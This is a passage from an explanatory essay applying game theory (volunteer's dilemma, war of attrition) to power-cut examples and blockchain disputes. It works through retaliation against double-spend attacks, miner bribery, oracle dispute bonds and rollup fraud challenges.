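| 1/2 | 0.4 hours | 2.9 hours | 7.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 hours | 3.3 hours | 10 | −2.5 |

Making quitters go on paying therefore lengthens the contest and raises the total paid. In all three rows, the car goes to the person who values it most. That is not guaranteed in the mixed equilibrium between players who know each other's values. In Wang's example of that equilibrium, with three firms in a market that has room for two, the most efficient firm leaves 52 percent of the time.

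### When one side's payment is the other side's loss

Now suppose the electricity company can't repair the fault tonight, but it has one generator to lend. Having it is worth V = 10 to either Ann or Bob, and a call costs C = 2. If only one of them phones, the company sends the generator to that house. If both phone or neither does, it chooses a house at random. The table gives Ann's expected payoff first.

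| | Bob phones | Bob does not phone |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann phones** | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |
| **Ann does not phone** | 0, 8 | 5, 5 |

In the original power cut, Ann's best reply to Bob's call was not to phone. Here it is to phone as well, because otherwise she gets nothing. She would also phone if he didn't. Both therefore phone and expect 3 each, although they would expect 5 each if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has an action that is best whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both take it than if neither does. The calls only affect who gets the electricity and don't produce any more of it.

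The dispute can also last much longer if a payment is not final. Say the company moves the generator to whoever phoned last, and whoever has it when the calls stop keeps it for the night. If Ann has it, Bob can spend 2 to take it from her, and Ann then faces the same choice. In the mixed equilibrium, as in the dollar auction, each gives up with probability C/V, here one in five, when it is their turn to call. Together they make V/C − 1 = 4 calls on average, which cost V − C = 8, while the generator is worth 10. There are also peaceful equilibria, as in the war of attrition. The double-spend model of Moroz and colleagues is a contest of this type, in which a thief and a victim can each pay to rewrite the ledger in their own favour.

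The charge s connects this game to the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose Ann's payment gives both players a benefit U but leaves Bob with a charge s, which he can shift to her by paying K. He has a reason to do so only if s is greater than K. If K = 2, he accepts a charge of 1 and no one pays again. If the charge is 5, he pays to shift it, and Ann then has the same reason to pay again. They are now in a war of attrition over a prize of 5, even though both still enjoy the original benefit. In the mixed equilibrium they waste s − K = 3 on further payments. If s is greater than U, the non-payer would rather nobody had paid.

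A payment can start a fight even if the benefit is not entirely private, as long as the part the other side loses is worth more than the cost of taking it back and the other side has a way to do that. If the payment is final, the same payoffs produce a race instead.

### How the four changes compare

The next table compares the examples. In each, the players randomise or keep their values private, so they have not agreed in advance who will give way.

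| Change to the game | Who pays | How long it lasts | How much the players waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five flatmates, with a charge of 30 on those who don't clean | One cleans, the others bear the charge | 12 days, instead of 24 without the charge | 240 between them beyond the cost of one cleaning, as without the charge |
| Five households that share the cost of phoning | All who phone, equally | One round | 2.1 of a possible 48, instead of 8 when each caller pays in full |
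| Three contestants for a car, with half the flow cost after quitting | All three, until the end | 2.9 hours, instead of 2.5 if quitters pay almost nothing | 7.5, the car's whole value to the average winner |
| Two households that can take a generator from each other | Each side in turn | 4 calls | 8 of 10 |

Lowering the cost of a call makes households better off when the benefit is shared, but increases waste when they compete for it. If the cost falls from 2 to 1 in the original power cut, the chance that nobody phones on a street of five drops from 0.13 to 0.06, and each household's expected payoff rises from 8 to 9. In the dispute over the generator, the same change raises the average number of calls from 4 to 9 and the waste from 8 to 9. A cost above 10 would end that dispute at once, but would leave the whole street without power in the original power cut.

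## Retaliation against a double-spend attack

Under the theory, the dispute over the generator could lead to a long fight or to immediate surrender. Moroz and colleagues studied a similar dispute between a thief and a victim, who can each pay to rewrite a ledger of cryptocurrency payments. They found conditions under which the dispute never starts. Their argument depends on how the ledger works and what rewriting it costs.

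### A ledger without an owner

A bank stops its customers from spending the same money twice by keeping the official record of their balances. Bitcoin, which someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto proposed in 2008, has no official record keeper. Computers around the world hold copies of the ledger, and anyone can compete to add to it.

Each payment carries a digital signature that only the owner of the coins can produce, so nobody else can spend them. But the owner can still sign two payments that spend the same coins, one to a shop and one to another account of her own, so the ledger needs a rule for deciding which payment counts.

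Participants called miners collect new payments into blocks, each of which refers to the block before it. To add a block, a miner has to find a number that makes the block pass an arbitrary mathematical test. Miners can find one only by making a vast number of guesses, but anyone can check the answer almost instantly, so a valid block is proof of work. The miner who finds it earns a block reward of new coins and the fees on its payments. Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty so that miners find a block about every ten minutes, however much computing power, or hashrate, they use.

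If two versions of the ledger exist, participants accept the one with the most work behind it. This is the heaviest-chain rule, which many writers call the longest-chain rule. As long as most of the hashrate follows the rule, honest miners will outpace anyone who tries to rewrite an old block. Someone with more than half of the hashrate can build a competing chain from an earlier block and eventually overtake the original. Replacing the original blocks is called a reorganisation.

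A double-spend attack uses this power to take back a payment. Suppose an attacker sends coins worth $10,000 to an exchange, a business that trades cryptocurrencies for ordinary money. The exchange waits for miners to add 20 blocks, its escrow period, and then pays him in dollars. Meanwhile, he secretly builds a competing chain in which the same coins go to another of his own accounts. He publishes this chain once he has the dollars. If it is heavier, everyone who follows the rule accepts it, and the exchange loses the coins after having already paid out the dollars.

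An exchange can sue a customer who double-spends if it knows who he is. Moroz and colleagues suggest that very large payments may mostly take place between parties who have some reason like this to trust each other. When the payer is a stranger, only the cost of the attack protects the payment.

### What one attack costs

The economist Eric Budish studied this cost in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (2018) and developed the argument in *Trust at Scale* (2024; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025). Anyone can become a miner, so people keep joining until the total cost of mining a block roughly equals the block reward. An attacker needs more computing power than these miners for as long as the attack lasts. The reward therefore determines the cost of an attack, and to deter attacks the reward must be large compared with what an attacker could steal.

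In Budish's main example, the exchange waits an hour before paying out, and the attacker spreads his payments over another hour. His cheapest plan is to use 1.43 times the honest miners' hashrate, which takes an average of 14 block times and costs as much as 20 block rewards. Each reward must then be at least 5 percent of the largest theft the system is meant to prevent. To deter a theft of $1 billion, the system has to pay miners $50 million every ten minutes, or $2.6 trillion a year. In Budish's comparison, a bank can manage with a few guards because a robber also fears the police and prison, but Bitcoin has only guards and needs enough of them on duty at every moment to defeat any attacker.

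These figures leave out the block rewards the attacker earns once his chain replaces the original. Budish's 2018 draft limited how many of these rewards he could collect. Moroz and colleagues removed the limit, as did Budish's later version.

Suppose the attacker has to produce as many blocks as there are in the escrow period. At the normal price, the hashrate for one block costs one block reward. Renting so much at once raises the price by a fraction κ, and news of the attack lowers the price of the coin by a fraction Δ. He therefore spends 1 + κ rewards per block and receives a reward that has shrunk to 1 − Δ of its former value. The difference is his net cost:

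C = (κ + Δ) × escrow blocks × block reward

How much hashrate he rents matters only through its effect on the price, because twice as much does the job in half the time.

For example, take a small cryptocurrency with a block reward of $500 and an escrow period of 20 blocks. If the rental price rises by 9 percent and the coin falls by 10 percent, the attacker spends $10,900 and earns rewards worth $9,000, so C is $1,900. By reversing the $10,000 payment, he makes a profit of $8,100. The exchange could make this attack unprofitable by waiting for 106 blocks instead of 20. (Budish also subtracts the fall in the value of the coins the attacker takes back, here another $1,000, which Moroz and colleagues leave out of the first attack.)

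If neither price moves, κ and Δ are both zero and so is C. The attacker's rewards then pay for the whole attack, so reversing a payment of any size is profitable. Neither a longer escrow period nor a larger block reward prevents this. Budish considers an attack with no friction unrealistic but treats the case as a useful benchmark.

Bitcoin may be safer because its mining machines have few other uses. A miner who destroyed confidence in the currency would destroy the value of his equipment. An attacker who rents machines for a few hours avoids this loss, but he needs to find enough machines for rent. Moroz and colleagues report that in early 2020, one rental market, NiceHash, offered about 0.5 percent of Bitcoin's total hashrate, but 70 times the total hashrate of Expanse, a small currency.

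### Letting the victim strike back

So far the victim has done nothing, but it could rent hashrate on the same market. If the exchange rents enough to make the original chain the heavier one again, it gets its coins back. The attacker can then extend his own chain, and so on.

Moroz and colleagues modeled this as the Retaliation game, in which an attacker and a defender take turns. We number the turns from 0, so that each turn's number is also the number of attacks already made. The attacker moves on even turns and the defender on odd ones. On each turn, the player can fight, which costs C, or quit, which ends the game and leaves the contested sum to the other side.

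Each attack damages confidence in the currency and so reduces the value of the coins that the two are fighting over. In the simplest version, every attack removes the same share, γ, of the original value V. A player who fights on turn t, and whose opponent then quits, gains

V(1 − γt) − C

Money already spent doesn't affect the choice. The attacker is anonymous, so he loses nothing more by quitting. The defender loses R by quitting, because customers may leave an exchange that has let itself be robbed and other thieves may target it. A turn is therefore profitable for the attacker if the expression above is greater than zero, and for the defender if it is greater than −R.

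The model combines a benefit that falls over time and players who differ from each other, both from Weesie's version of the volunteer's dilemma, with a contest from the war of attrition in which both sides pay to continue. It differs from Weesie's version mainly in that, as Moroz and colleagues write, one player's payment "does not make the benefit free for the other actor".

This difference turns being last from a disadvantage into an advantage. In the shared flat, Ann had the latest date on which cleaning was still worthwhile, so the others could wait for her and she had to clean on the first day. In the Retaliation game, the player with the last profitable move ends up with the contested sum because the other gives up at the first opportunity.

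### Who has the last profitable move

Let V be 10,000, γ be 0.1 and C be 1,900, as in the example above. The next table shows the late turns.

| Turn | Player | Contested sum | Gain from fighting if the other then quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Attacker | 4,000 | 2,100 |
| 7 | Defender | 3,000 | 1,100 |
| 8 | Attacker | 2,000 | 100 |
| 9 | Defender | 1,000 | −900 |
| 10 | Attacker | 0 | −1,900 |

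Suppose first that R is 1,500. Backward induction starts at turn 10, where the attacker certainly quits, because he would pay 1,900 for worthless coins. The defender therefore knows on turn 9 that one more counterattack will end the fight. It would lose 900 by fighting and 1,500 by quitting, so it fights.

On turn 8, the attacker could still make 100 if the defender gave up. But he knows the defender will fight on turn 9, and he would then lose his 1,900, so he quits. The defender therefore fights on turn 7, knowing the attacker will quit next, and gains 1,100. The same reasoning applies to each earlier pair of turns. The defender would fight on every odd turn up to turn 9, and the attacker would quit on every even one, including turn 0, so no attack takes place and neither side spends anything.

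The argument works whatever the numbers, as long as the defender has the last profitable move. The attacker always quits after his last profitable turn, so the defender will fight on its last profitable turn, and the attacker gains nothing by fighting just before it. The defender has even more reason to fight on earlier turns, because the contested sum is larger then. Unlike Bob's refusal to phone, the defender's threat is credible, because the defender would do better by carrying it out than by backing down.

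If R is reduced to 500, the defender quits on turn 9, because it would rather lose 500 than 900. The attacker can therefore fight on turn 8 and keep his 100. A counterattack on turn 7 would then waste 1,900, so the defender quits there too, and the reasoning again repeats back to the start. The attacker steals the 10,000 on turn 0 for a profit of 8,100. A counterattack on turn 1 would cost only 1,900 and recover coins worth 9,000, but the defender doesn't make one because the attacker would fight back.

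Moroz and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees the outcome without any need to count turns:

R > γV

A reputation loss R greater than γV is enough to prevent the attack. On the attacker's last profitable turn, the contested sum is at least C. One turn later, the sum has fallen by at most γV, so the defender loses at most γV by fighting. This is less than the R it would lose by quitting, so it fights and moves last. With V = 10,000 and γ = 0.1, any reputation loss above 1,000 prevents the attack, whatever C is.

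### A result that depends on odd and even

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the rental price rises by 0.5 percent instead of 9 percent, which lowers C to 1,050, and R is 100. The attacker's last profitable turn is still turn 8. On turn 9, the defender would pay 1,050 for coins worth 1,000, and it would rather lose 50 by fighting than 100 by giving up. So it fights, and the attacker never starts. A reputation loss of 100 is enough to protect a payment of 10,000 here, whereas a loss of 500 wasn't enough when attacks were more expensive.

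The next table shows how large a reputation loss the defender needs at various costs, with V = 10,000 and γ = 0.1.

| Net cost of an attack, C | Attacker's last profitable turn | Reputation loss needed to prevent the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 950 | 8 | None |
| 1,050 | 8 | More than 50 |
| 1,900 | 8 | More than 900 |
| 2,100 | 6 | None |
| 3,900 | 6 | More than 900 |
| 4,100 | 4 | None |

As C rises, the required loss repeatedly climbs from zero to nearly 1,000 and then drops back to zero. If C is between 2,000 and 3,000, for example, turn 7 is the last turn on which the coins are worth more than an attack. That turn belongs to the defender, so it needs no reputation. If C is between 1,000 and 2,000, the last such turn is turn 8, and only the fear of losing customers will make the defender fight on turn 9. The defender needs a reputation loss for half of the values of C between 0 and 10,000.

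Raising the cost of an attack can therefore make the system less safe. A defender with R = 500 is secure when an attack costs 950 but helpless when it costs 1,900. The difference comes from whose turn it is when the money runs out, not from the defender's resources or determination.

Small changes in the damage to the currency have the same effect. In the case where the theft succeeded, with C = 1,900 and R = 500, if each attack removes 11 percent of the original value instead of 10, turn 7 is the last on which the coins are worth the cost, and the attacker stays away. He also stays away if each attack removes 10 percent of the coin's current value instead of its original value. Moroz and colleagues mention both patterns of decline as possibilities. Under the second, the fight could go on longer, but the sum falls by less each time, so any reputation loss above γC, here 190, is enough to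 keep the attacker away.

The safety condition is more useful than the exact solution because it doesn't require counting turns. If R is well above γV, an exchange doesn't need to know whether C is 950 or 1,900. The condition is easiest to meet for small payments, since R probably doesn't shrink in proportion to the sum stolen. For a payment of $10 million, an exchange's reputation loss would have to exceed $1 million to meet the condition.

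### What each side has to know

In the model, both players know V, C, γ and R, and each knows that the other knows them, but real players would have to guess. The attacker can look up the price of hashrate but can hardly know how many customers an exchange would lose, and the exchange may not know either.

Uncertainty about R could lead to fights that the basic model rules out. With complete information, nobody counterattacks, because either the threat prevents the first attack or the victim gives up at once. But if the attacker can't tell whether R is 500 or 1,500, an exchange with an R of 500 has a reason to counterattack on turn 1, hoping he will think its R is 1,500 and quit. If he quits, the exchange recovers 9,000 at a cost of 1,900, but he may suspect a bluff and fight on. Lovejoy reported what look like real counterattacks in *Reorgs on Bitcoin Gold*, and explaining them requires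 something beyond the basic model, such as hidden losses or miscalculation.

The assumption that both sides pay the same C matters less. With R = 1,500, the defender would still fight on turn 9 if its cost were as high as 2,500 and the attacker's were 1,900. Moroz and colleagues also note that the defender has an advantage they left out for simplicity. The first attack usually has to replace all the blocks of the escrow period, while each later one only has to overtake the chain that has just taken the lead.

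In the model, an attack that the defender reverses also costs the attacker only 1,900. That figure is net of the block rewards, which the attacker loses if the defender restores the original chain. In the example, a failed attack would cost him the full 10,900 he spent on hashrate. This makes a first attack against a determined defender much less attractive. But it also gives the attacker more to gain by continuing once the fight has begun, because he can recover the earlier rewards if his chain takes the lead again.

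### If the prize does not shrink

The game has a last profitable move only because the model assumes that fighting becomes less profitable with every attack. Moroz and colleagues call this assumption mild, but their evidence for it is mixed. They describe the aftermath of three attacks, and the coin's price fell after one, stayed fairly stable after another and rose after the third.

The outcome can be the same without a falling price if the cost of attacking rises, for instance because each side has to borrow more and more to continue. If the contested sum stayed at 10,000 and each attack cost 1,000 more than the one before, the gains in the table of late turns would be the same, and so would the winner.

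If neither changes, there is no last profitable move. The Retaliation game then has the same range of equilibria as other wars of attrition, including one in which the attacker never starts and one in which the defender gives up at once. In a mixed equilibrium with V = 10,000, C = 1,900 and R = 500, the defender quits with probability 0.19 on each of its turns, and the attacker quits with probability 0.18 after each counterattack. Once begun, a fight lasts 5.4 attacks on average, which together cost slightly more than the sum in dispute.

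This may explain why the software developer David Vorick concluded in 2019 that retaliation would not deter attackers. According to Moroz and colleagues, who reached the opposite conclusion, he analysed retaliation informally and did not assume that the profit from each attack falls. Both conclusions are possible in the game without an end.

*ADESS* (Aronoff and Ardis, 2023) moves some way towards Vorick's position, even though Aronoff also co-wrote the retaliation model. In its version, attacker and victim face the same payoffs, and each decides after every block whether to mine another. The winner collects the contested payment and the rewards for all the blocks on the winning chain. As long as the mining puzzle doesn't get harder, the prize grows while the cost of the next block stays the same, so neither side reaches a point where it would certainly stop. Aronoff and Ardis conclude that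 a range of outcomes is possible and that the standard proof-of-work rules neither deter nor promote double-spend attacks. Any deterrence has to come from outside the rules, for example from limits on how much an attacker can borrow.

The two papers don't contradict each other, because the first assumes that the players differ and that the fight must end, while the second drops both assumptions. A real fight probably can't go on forever, since somebody will run out of money or hashrate. Limited budgets were enough to prevent escalation in O'Neill's dollar auction, but his bidders knew each other's budgets exactly. An attacker who knows only that the fight must end at some point can't work out who will have the last profitable move.

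### Being ready to strike back

A counterattack also has to be possible in practice. The computer scientist Joseph Bonneau considered the idea in 2016 and thought it would place too great a burden on recipients of payments, who would have to watch the ledger constantly and be willing to fight. Moroz and colleagues agree that this is difficult and changes what users have to do to be safe. The victim must prepare the software in advance and set it to respond automatically to a deep reorganisation. They expect this to become easier as rental markets develop, and suggest that users could pay a specialised service to do it.

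Budish raises the same difficulty in his reply. He accepts that the argument is valid as game theory, but objects that it requires every large participant to be "able and willing to conduct a 51% attack on a moment's notice". The objection is serious for a global financial system, which is what he has in mind, but weaker for a small currency that trades on a handful of exchanges.

The number of potential victims that must be prepared to deter an attack depends on whether the attacker can tell which exchanges are prepared. If he can, he will rob one of the others, and preparation protects only those who pay for it. If he can't, he has to consider his average gain across all of them. In the running example, he gains 8,100 from an unprepared victim and loses 1,900 to a prepared one that he can't outlast, so an attack is unprofitable only if more than 81 percent of potential victims are prepared.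 In general, the share has to exceed 1 − C/V, so a cheaper attack requires more of them to be prepared. With C = 1,050, the share would have to be almost 90 percent.

Once enough exchanges are ready to retaliate, the rest are safe without paying anything, so each would like the others to bear the expense. This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, except that it takes many volunteers instead of one. A service that protected many exchanges at once would reduce the problem by spreading the cost of software and monitoring over all of them, much as a police force does for banks.

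In a more recent reply, *Achieving Consensus on Blockchains*, Ebrahimi, Guennewig and colleagues (2025) argue that users can prevent double-spending by refusing to accept any chain that branches off before an agreed checkpoint. In their model, this rule is an equilibrium even if one miner controls a large share of the hashrate, so they conclude that the ability to counterattack isn't necessary for security. This doesn't contradict Moroz and colleagues, who claimed only that retaliation could be sufficient. However, because news of a block takes time to spread, users could disagree about where the checkpoint is and end up with permanently different ledgers.

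### Several victims of one attack

Moroz and colleagues leave open what happens if an attacker robs several victims at once. They suspect that this would help the attacker, because he would have more to lose by quitting than any single victim would. Under their payoffs, this could be a serious problem.

Suppose one reorganisation reverses five payments of 10,000, each to a different exchange. An attack still costs 1,900 and removes 10 percent of the original value. Each exchange has R = 1,500, which was enough to protect it when it was the only victim, but the attacker is now fighting for 50,000. All five payments are on the original chain, so any one exchange can recover everybody's money by restoring that chain. The other four would benefit without paying, so the victims face a volunteer's dilemma.

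On turn 9, a counterattack would give each exchange coins worth 1,000 and save it from a reputation loss of 1,500, a total benefit of 2,500. It would cost the exchange that carried it out 1,900. If the five exchanges randomise independently, the formula for the volunteer's dilemma gives a 71 percent chance that none of them counterattacks. The attacker is therefore willing to fight on turn 8, when he stands to win coins worth 10,000. The exchanges know this, so none of them finds it worthwhile to counterattack on turn 7 or earlier. The attacker takes the whole 50,000 unopposed, even though every victim meets the condition R > γV.

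The victims could prevent this by agreeing in advance which of them will respond. The chosen exchange would be in the same position as a single victim. It would rather lose 900 on turn 9 than lose 1,500, so its threat would be credible and the attacker would stay away. It would never have to carry out the threat, so its only cost would be that of staying ready. However, the exchanges have to make the agreement before they know which of them will be victims, and each has the usual reason to hope that another will take the job.

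## Bribes, dispute bonds and fraud challenges on blockchains

In the Retaliation game, neither side recovers the money it spends on an attack, even if the other side then strikes back. In other blockchain disputes, the loser may pay nothing or may pay the winner. These rules affect how long a dispute lasts and how much of the contested sum it uses up.

### Paying miners to ignore a claim

Instead of renting hashrate, a party to a dispute can pay miners to favour its transaction. Such bribes can target a hashed time-locked contract, which holds money for one of two people. Ann can collect it by publishing a secret code before a deadline, and Bob can collect it after the deadline if she hasn't. People use these contracts, for example, to swap coins between blockchains. Suppose the contract holds V = 10,000 and Ann has the code. Bob can still get the money if miners leave her transaction out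 of the ledger until the deadline passes.

*MAD-HTLC* (Tsabary, Yechieli and colleagues, 2020) showed how cheap this can be. Suppose there are 100 equally powerful miners. Ann offers 1 more than the normal fee, and Bob offers a bribe of b above the normal fee for his transaction, which is valid only after the deadline. The miner of the last block before the deadline can take Ann's 1 now, or ignore her for a 1 percent chance of mining the next block and collecting Bob's bribe. He ignores her if 0.01 × b is greater than 1, so any bribe above 100 is enough. Every earlier miner can work this out and faces the same choice, so the bribe doesn't have to increase with the length of the wait. Tsabary and colleagues found a payment channel (an arrangement for making many payments without recording each one on the ledger) in which a bribe of $2 could have captured more than $25,000.

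Ann can defend herself by offering a higher fee. Bob gains nothing by offering more than 10,000, so an extra fee of slightly more than 100 beats any bribe he could profit from. Her fee can be much smaller than his bribe because the next miner is certain to receive her fee, while each miner has only a small chance of receiving the bribe.

If miners differ in size, a distant deadline can also protect Ann. A bribe 25 times as large as her extra fee tempts only miners with more than 4 percent of the hashrate. Suppose the miners below that size have a tenth of the hashrate between them. Because they will take Ann's fee, the chance that her transaction is still waiting falls by at least a tenth with each block, and so does the value of holding out for the bribe. Even a miner with 40 percent of the hashrate would rather take the fee if the deadline is at least 22 blocks away. *A Composable Game-Theoretic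 Framework for Blockchains* (2025) applies similar reasoning to Bitcoin contracts with a deadline of 144 blocks, or about a day. It finds them safe as long as the bribe stays below about 36 times the victim's fee in one case and about 4 times in another.

### Who pays for a failed bribe

If a miner confirms Ann's transaction, Bob's becomes invalid and he owes nothing. Users generally pay a transaction fee only if their transaction gets into the block, as in the model in *Multiple Proposer Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2025).

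This makes the dispute more like an ordinary auction than a war of attrition. A higher offer replaces the last one instead of adding to it, and only the winner pays the miner. If Ann and Bob each value the sum at 10,000 and a miner could collect from either of them immediately, their offers could rise to 10,000 but no further. In the mixed equilibrium of the war of attrition, they would also spend 10,000 between them on average, but some fights would cost far more, and the loser would pay as much as the winner.

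Bob can also offer a bribe that he owes whether or not the attack succeeds. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (2024) distinguishes "guided" bribes, which a participant earns by following instructions, from "effective" bribes, which depend on the attack succeeding. If Ann and Bob both used guided bribes, they would be in a war of attrition, because each would pay for every block in which a miner obeyed and the loser would get no refund. The scheme in *Decentralized Exchange that Mitigate a Bribery Attack* (2025) is closer to an auction. Miners register for a bribe while they ignore Ann, and Bob pays them after the deadline. If the attempt fails, he loses little more than the fee for setting up the bribe contract.

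Bribes can also pay for a double-spend attack. Liao and Katz described an attacker who offers miners large fees that exist only on his version of the ledger. If that version loses, he pays nothing, and the miners who worked on it lose their rewards. According to Moroz and colleagues, Judmayer and co-authors later wrote, in 2019, that a victim who counterattacks starts a "bidding game".

Moroz and colleagues argue that the threat of retaliation also deters this attack, but it is probably less effective here. In the $10,000 example, more than 81 percent of potential victims had to be ready to retaliate. If a failed attack cost the attacker only $10, that share would have to be almost 99.9 percent. However, miners might refuse such an offer or demand a much larger bribe, because they would bear the loss from a failed attack.

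Tsabary and colleagues propose a contract that makes Bob's attempt pointless. Bob also has to publish a code to collect the money, and any miner who has both codes can take it instead, so Bob can't win by publishing his code once Ann has published hers. He might still do so out of spite, so the contract also holds a deposit from him, which miners can take in the same way. If the deposit is 500, he would lose 500 by contesting Ann's claim.

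### Bonds that go to the winner

A program on a blockchain can't look up who won an election or a football match, so it may rely on an oracle, a service that supplies outside facts. In oracle systems such as Reality.eth and Augur, anyone who disputes an answer has to post a larger bond than the one backing it, and the winner collects from the loser. In the simplified example below, each bond is twice the previous one and the winner takes everything.

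| Bond | Who posts it | Ann's total | Bob's total | Gain for that person if the other stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Ann | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | Bob | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 400 | Ann | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| 800 | Bob | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1,600 | Ann | 2,100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If Bob stops here, Ann gets her 2,100 back and collects his 1,000. Together they lose only transaction fees and the use of their money during the dispute. If the system destroyed the bonds, as fighting destroys resources in a war of attrition, they would together be 3,100 poorer.

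The transfer also gives Bob more reason to continue. His next bond would be 3,200. If Ann then stopped, he would be 2,100 ahead instead of 1,000 behind, an improvement of 3,100. If he lost, he would be another 3,200 down. Continuing is worthwhile if his chance of winning is above 3,200/6,300, or 51 percent. The threshold was 67 percent for his first challenge, and it falls towards 50 as the bonds grow. If the system destroyed the bonds, he would post another 3,200 only if having his answer accepted was worth more than that to him.

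Someone who is sure of being right should therefore keep posting bonds, provided that the system will eventually recognise the right answer. If the last bond simply wins, the richer side can outlast the other and take its money. The twentieth bond in this sequence would be more than 52 million. If the budgets were known, they could determine the winner in advance, as in O'Neill's dollar auction, but the richer side would win whether or not it was right.

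In some systems, jurors decide disputes. In *Accord* (2026), the parties can appeal, and jurors who voted for the final ruling share the stakes of those who didn't. Its example is a dispute between a client and a developer over 2,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Filing costs 15 USDC in jurors' fees and 5 USDC for a bounty pool, and a ruling without an appeal takes about four days. Jurors can be bribed too, so applications should bring only disputes worth less than it would cost to control the outcome by bribing jurors or acquiring a majority of the stake.

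Paying the winner from the loser's bond also helps an honest party that faces many opponents. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) describes a tournament of rival claims in which the winner of each dispute can use the reward immediately in the next round. An honest party therefore needs about the same capital no matter how many false claims it has to defeat. If each dispute destroyed the money, the honest party would need new funds for every opponent.

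### One honest challenger

An optimistic rollup processes transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and posts claims about the results to it. Ethereum accepts a claim unless somebody challenges it within a set period, usually about a week. A false claim could let its author steal users' deposits. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three leading rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, together held more than $30 billion in February 2025.

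*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) explains how Ethereum can settle a dispute without repeating the whole computation. The two sides repeatedly divide the computation and choose the part they disagree about, until a single step remains for Ethereum to check. An honest challenger will win if she can afford every move and makes each one in time. One such challenger is enough to protect every user, and the others benefit without paying, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

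Somebody first has to notice the fraud, which means checking claims that are nearly always true. Each user would like to leave this to the others, a problem blockchain researchers call the verifier's dilemma. Unlike in the power cut, the danger depends on what people do. If everybody checks, fraud is unprofitable, but checking is wasted effort if nobody commits fraud.

A simple model shows how the two sides affect each other. Suppose a false claim earns its author 90 if nobody checks it, and loses him a deposit of 10 if somebody does. He is indifferent between honesty and fraud if the chance that nobody checks, x, satisfies

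90x = 10(1 − x), so x = 0.1

Each of N users can check a claim at a cost of K = 0.05 and would lose U = 10 to a successful fraud. If a share g of claims is false and each user refrains from checking with probability q, a user is indifferent when

K = g × q^(N−1) × U

Since q^N must equal 0.1, these conditions give the following results:

| Users able to check | Each one checks | Nobody checks | False claims | Successful frauds |
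|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 4.0% | 0.40% |

The chance that nobody checks is the same for any number of users, because it depends only on the fraudster's payoffs. But in a larger group, each user can rely more on the others, so fraud must be more common before checking is worth the effort. Making checks easier reduces fraud without changing the chance that a given fraud escapes notice. Arbitrum cites a study of rollups that also found only a mixed equilibrium when checking earns no reward.

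*BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki, 2024) studies the verifier's dilemma in a different setting, where a group of participants votes on each new block. BAR stands for Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Byzantine participants may do anything, altruistic ones always follow the rules, and rational ones pursue their own gain. In a BAR Nash equilibrium, each rational participant chooses the strategy with the best payoff in the worst case that the Byzantine participants could cause, given what everyone else does.

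Under the standard rules, honest checking is almost never such an equilibrium. Free-riding is the only globally stable equilibrium, meaning it holds for any numbers of Byzantine and rational participants below certain limits. Reynouard and colleagues found that fines make honest checking stable against small changes in these numbers, and fines combined with deliberate errors make it globally stable.

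The errors matter because a fine for missing fraud has little effect if fraud almost never happens. In the example above, suppose the system planted an error in 1 percent of claims and fined each user who missed one. With any fine above 5, checking would be worth its cost of 0.05 even if there was no real fraud and everyone else was checking too, so nobody could save money by relying on the others. Arbitrum suggests that future versions of its system could include "attention challenges" that reward participants for checking.

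### Keeping the defence affordable

An attacker who can't win a dispute may still try to delay the result or make the defenders run out of money. In Arbitrum's original protocol, an attacker could delay the result by placing one stake on a false claim and many on the true one, then losing disputes to himself as slowly as possible. Alvarez and colleagues calculated that N stakes could delay the result by about 2N challenge periods, each roughly a week. To prevent this, Arbitrum allowed only a short list of known parties to take part. Each honest party also had to post its own stake, since it couldn't be sure that the others were honest.

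BoLD, which replaced this protocol in February 2025, ties each stake to a complete history of the computation instead of to a person. Only one history is correct, so any honest party can take over a defence another has begun without having to trust anyone. One honest stake is enough, and people can pool their money to provide it. A dispute adds at most about a week, for a maximum total delay of about 14 days.

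To post a claim on Arbitrum, a participant must put up a large bond of 3,600 ETH, Ethereum's currency. Later stages of a dispute require 555 and 79 ETH more. Arbitrum based the first bond on the harm from a week's delay. Its main chain held about $3.4 billion in October 2024, and if that money could have earned 5 percent a year elsewhere, delaying all withdrawals by a week would have cost users about $3.3 million. Users bear this cost whether or not they help with the defence, so it gives them no reason to volunteer once a dispute has begun.

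According to Arbitrum, attackers must spend $6.46 for every $1 that defenders need, even when Ethereum's transaction fees are very high. Defending against a $1 billion attack would therefore take about $155 million, most of which the defenders would get back. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* gives the ratio as 10 to 1. A higher ratio would require larger bonds from both sides. At 1,000 to 1, opening a challenge would take a bond of 1 million ETH.

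*Fraud Proof Protocols*, a post on Arbitrum's research forum, shows how the size of the bond affects the cost of defence. Suppose each false claim requires a bond of B and costs the defender P to answer. An attacker with a budget of T can make T/B false claims, so the defender needs at most

(T/B) × P + B

A small bond allows many attacks, while a large one is expensive for the defender to post. If the attacker has a budget of T and the defender must spend P to counter each attack, the defender needs the least money, 2√(TP), when the bond B is √(TP). This amount only doubles when the attacker's budget quadruples. If P is 1.3 ETH, a defender needs about 4,000 ETH against an attacker with 3 million ETH.

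BoLD gives defenders only 1 percent of the bonds that attackers lose, although a larger share might discourage free-riding. The rest goes to the treasury of the organisation that governs Arbitrum. If defenders received everything, an attacker could also post the honest bond and win back his own penalty.

Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025) studied this problem in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*. Suppose a fraudster's deposit of 100 goes to the first successful challenger. If he successfully challenges himself before anyone else does, he loses nothing. If the system destroys half of the deposit, he loses at least 50.

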